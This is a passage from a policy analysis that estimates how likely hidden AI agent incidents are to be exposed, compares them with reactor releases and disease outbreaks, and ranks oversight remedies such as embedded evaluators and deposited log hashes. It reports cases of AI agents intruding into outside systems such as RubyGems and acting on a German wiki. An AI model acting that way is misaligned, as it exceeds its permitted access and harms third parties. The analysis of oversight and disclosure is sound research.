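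For AI incidents inside a developer's network, outsiders mostly rely on what the developer publishes. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates for some of the cases that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September 2026. The dates run from 25 May to 9 August, so OpenAI had known about these cases for 38 to 114 days before disclosing them. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) adds that the six reports did not cover every case the company knew about. The 0.05 is a guess at how often a leak or an unrelated investigation would expose such an incident if the developer said nothing.

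Outsiders are more likely to notice an incident when an agent reaches someone else's system. The Standard reports that OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after third parties had reported it. But the victims in the Medicare, Gemini and most of the Claude cases apparently noticed nothing.

Tracing is uncertain even when the damage is obvious. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites the computer worm Stuxnet, which made centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant malfunction for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people. A developer whose agent disabled a power grid might hope for a similar misunderstanding, so the table gives tracing only 0.6 in the mass-harm case. Hopp and colleagues could narrow the source of the ruthenium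 cloud further because the air filter matched fuel from one Russian reactor type, and Mayak routinely reprocesses that fuel.

The rules partly determine whether outsiders can classify an event. A new pathogen that spreads across borders is plainly reportable, whatever its origin. By contrast, according to The Standard, OpenAI said it had not disclosed its agents' use of the German wiki because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

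AI does better than the older hazards only on the last step. An outsider who learns about an incident inside a developer's network probably heard about it from an employee, who may also have the internal messages. After an explosion at a reactor, ministers can claim that nobody told them, even though the staff can't plausibly claim to have missed it.

### Where the gap comes from

Outsiders are about 25 times as likely to complete all four steps for a reactor release as for an AI incident inside a developer's network. Nearly all of that gap comes from noticing, which has a probability of 0.98 for the reactor release and 0.05 for the AI incident, a factor of about 20. Classifying widens the gap by a factor of 1.8, and tracing doesn't change it. The last step narrows it somewhat, because outsiders have a better chance of proving what the AI developer knew.

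When an AI incident reaches a third party, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 13, spread over all four steps: 3.3 for noticing, 1.8 each for tracing and classifying, and 1.25 for showing knowledge. Even if the victim were certain to notice the agent, the penalty needed would fall only from 33 to 10.

Disease differs from both radiation and most AI incidents because an outbreak that nobody notices usually gets bigger. If each patient has a small chance q of prompting an alarm, and those chances are independent, the chance that at least one of n patients does so is:

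**P(noticed) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

With q at half of one per cent, ten patients give a 5 per cent chance, 100 give 39 per cent and 1,000 give 99 per cent. A government that stays silent while an outbreak spreads is therefore making its own exposure more likely. An agent that copies a database and stops leaves the same few records behind, and the victim may delete them. (Some AI incidents do grow, as the agents' activity on the German wiki did.)

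### Whether deniability changes behaviour

The formula assumes that parties are more likely to stay silent when they can get away with it. Meningitis reporting in Africa offers a test. After an outbreak during the Hajj in 1987, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and a country that reported cases risked closer checks on its pilgrims. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared meningitis reporting by 54 African countries before and after the requirement.

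The number of countries reporting any cases fell sharply, mostly outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. A country inside the belt would not have been believed if it had suddenly reported no meningitis. In 1996 a new scheme began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic, and reporting rose again, most steeply outside the belt.

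Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that such data cannot prove cause and effect. When they used measles reporting as a control, the fall after 1988 was only weakly significant, though the later rise remained clear. Still, the countries that could most easily deny an outbreak were the ones that stopped reporting, as the formula predicts. AI developers with incidents inside their own networks are in a position similar to that of the countries outside the belt.

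*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that companies caught hiding a cyberattack lost, on average, about five times as much of their market value as those that disclosed one. The penalty for hiding alone is probably smaller, because the hidden attacks were more severe on two separate measures of damage.

Based on the best guesses, a fivefold penalty would be enough to deter silence about a reactor release, an outbreak or an AI incident that causes mass harm. It would have to be nearly seven times larger for an intrusion into another company, and about 13 times larger for an incident inside a developer's network.

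### Changing the guesses

No one has measured these probabilities, so the result is useful only if it still holds when they are somewhat wrong. The next table shows the result when one probability at a time is set to either end of its range and the other three stay at their best guesses.

| Case | Penalty at best guess | Lowest and highest when one step changes | Step that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
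| Large reactor release | 2.5 | 1.6–4.2 | Showing knowledge |
| Outbreak of a new pathogen | 3.7 | 2.4–7.3 | Showing knowledge |
| AI, inside the network | 63 | 16–320 | Noticing |
| AI, third party | 33 | 17–100 | Noticing |
| AI, visible mass harm | 3.8 | 2.4–9.4 | Showing knowledge |

No single change takes the penalty needed for a visible case above 9.4 or for a quiet one below about 16, so the visible cases still need smaller penalties. The same is true if every guess about one group is wrong in the same direction. With all four steps at their worst for outsiders, an AI incident with mass harm needs a penalty of 25, which is still below 33. The order would reverse only if the guesses were too high for the visible cases and too low for the quiet ones.

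The order within each group is much less certain. A reactor release ranks above an outbreak mainly because of the assumption that a release is easier to trace and that it is easier to show what the government knew about it. An AI incident with mass harm could rank above or below either.

The third-party row also assumes that the developer runs the model on its own servers. If a stranger runs an open-weight model, the chance of tracing the operator might be only 0.08, as in the earlier example. The required penalty would then rise from 33 to about 210, and the developer would not be the party to punish.

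### Late exposure and suspicion

A hidden incident can still be exposed after the first year. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure each year, as in the earlier example, the penalty needed for an incident inside a developer's network falls from 63 to about 8 when ten years are counted instead of one. If a third-party incident has the same 5 per cent chance in each year after the first, the penalty needed falls from 33 to 18. Over ten years, the internal incident is the riskier one to hide, because whoever exposes it can probably show whose it was and who knew.

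For an executive who expects to leave in three years, the penalties needed to deter silence are about 22 for the internal incident and 27 for the other, so silence is still attractive in both cases. The calculation also assumes that the evidence lasts, but some logs expire within months.

People who study breaches disagree about how many eventually become public. Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake detection company, says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that cybersecurity problems "tend to become public". Researchers writing for CLS Blue Sky Blog think investors will probably never learn of attacks that companies leave unreported. They note that public companies disclosed about 300 attacks between 2010 and 2015, while one outside report counted more than 20,000 breaches in the American private sector. The gap gives little support to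 Colman's view, though the two totals cover different sets of companies and so can't be used to calculate a disclosure rate.

Others may also punish a silent party on suspicion alone. If s is the chance of suspicion without proof, H the harm it causes (in multiples of the cost of reporting) and P the chance of completing all four steps, the penalty needed becomes:

**penalty needed = (1 − s × H) / P**

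For a third-party AI incident, a 20 per cent chance of suspicion that costs twice as much as reporting lowers the penalty needed from 33 to 20. But only suspicion that reporting would have prevented should count. If people suspect a developer that reports one incident of hiding others, reporting might reduce the chance of suspicion only from 20 to 15 per cent, and the penalty needed would be 30.

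Between states, suspicion alone can be enough to make silence a bad choice. If silence carries a one-in-ten chance of retaliation, and retaliation would do a state 20 times as much harm as reporting, the state does better to report even if nobody could ever prove anything. But enforcing honesty through suspicion is dangerous. Baliga and colleagues describe how American investigators in 1998 initially blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

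In their model, a state deterring several possible attackers may do better to commit to a milder response when the evidence is especially ambiguous. The model concerns deliberate attacks, but the argument is stronger for accidents, because punishing the wrong state for an accident could start a conflict nobody intended.

### Ranking the remedies

The same figures can show which remedies would help most. The changes in probability below are also judgements, and each row applies one remedy alone.

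| Remedy | Step it improves | Penalty needed, inside the network (now 63) | Penalty needed, third party (now 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator who can report without permission | Noticing, from 0.05 to 0.4 inside and 0.3 to 0.6 outside | 8 | 17 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Noticing, from 0.05 to 0.15 inside and 0.3 to 0.4 outside | 21 | 25 |
| Short early notice with a broad trigger | Classifying, from 0.5 to 0.9 | 35 | 19 |
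| Hashes of logs deposited outside the company | Showing knowledge, from 0.7 to 0.9 inside and 0.4 to 0.7 outside | 49 | 19 |
| Systematic searches of public websites | Noticing, from 0.3 to 0.5 outside | 63 | 20 |
| Signatures on all agents' web requests | Tracing, from 0.5 to 0.8 outside | 63 | 21 |

For incidents inside a developer's network, the embedded evaluator ranks first by a wide margin, and would still rank first if it raised the chance of noticing an incident only to 0.2. The other measures accomplish little unless incidents are more likely to be noticed. A broad trigger and deposited hashes together reduce the penalty needed only to 27, because nobody asks to see a log of an event they haven't heard about. Adding the evaluator reduces it to about 3.4, close to the figure for an outbreak.

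For incidents that reach a third party, the top five or so remedies are too close to rank confidently, and combining them matters more than choosing among them. Searches, signatures, a broad trigger and deposited hashes would together reduce the penalty needed from 33 to about 4.

Searching could also weaken deterrence, a drawback the table leaves out. Baliga and colleagues find that better detection strengthens deterrence if it doesn't affect how identifiable attackers are, but can weaken it if the additional attacks detected are hard to trace to a source. They also show that when one party becomes more suspect, others can escape blame more easily. If people assume after the wiki case that every stray agent belongs to OpenAI, another developer's agents may attract less suspicion. Searches are therefore more useful when combined with signatures or another way to trace what they find.

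Making reports cheaper would help in all five cases. The multiples stay the same, but if a report costs half as much, the penalty in dollars can be halved too. Vaccine supplies lowered the cost of reporting meningitis by giving countries something in return. Developers may not get the same relief without a change in the law. Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a policy nonprofit, told Bloomberg Government that taking part in a well-designed reporting system gives a company evidence of reasonable conduct if someone sues it. But researchers writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog observe that lawsuits follow the disclosure of a cyberattack almost automatically.
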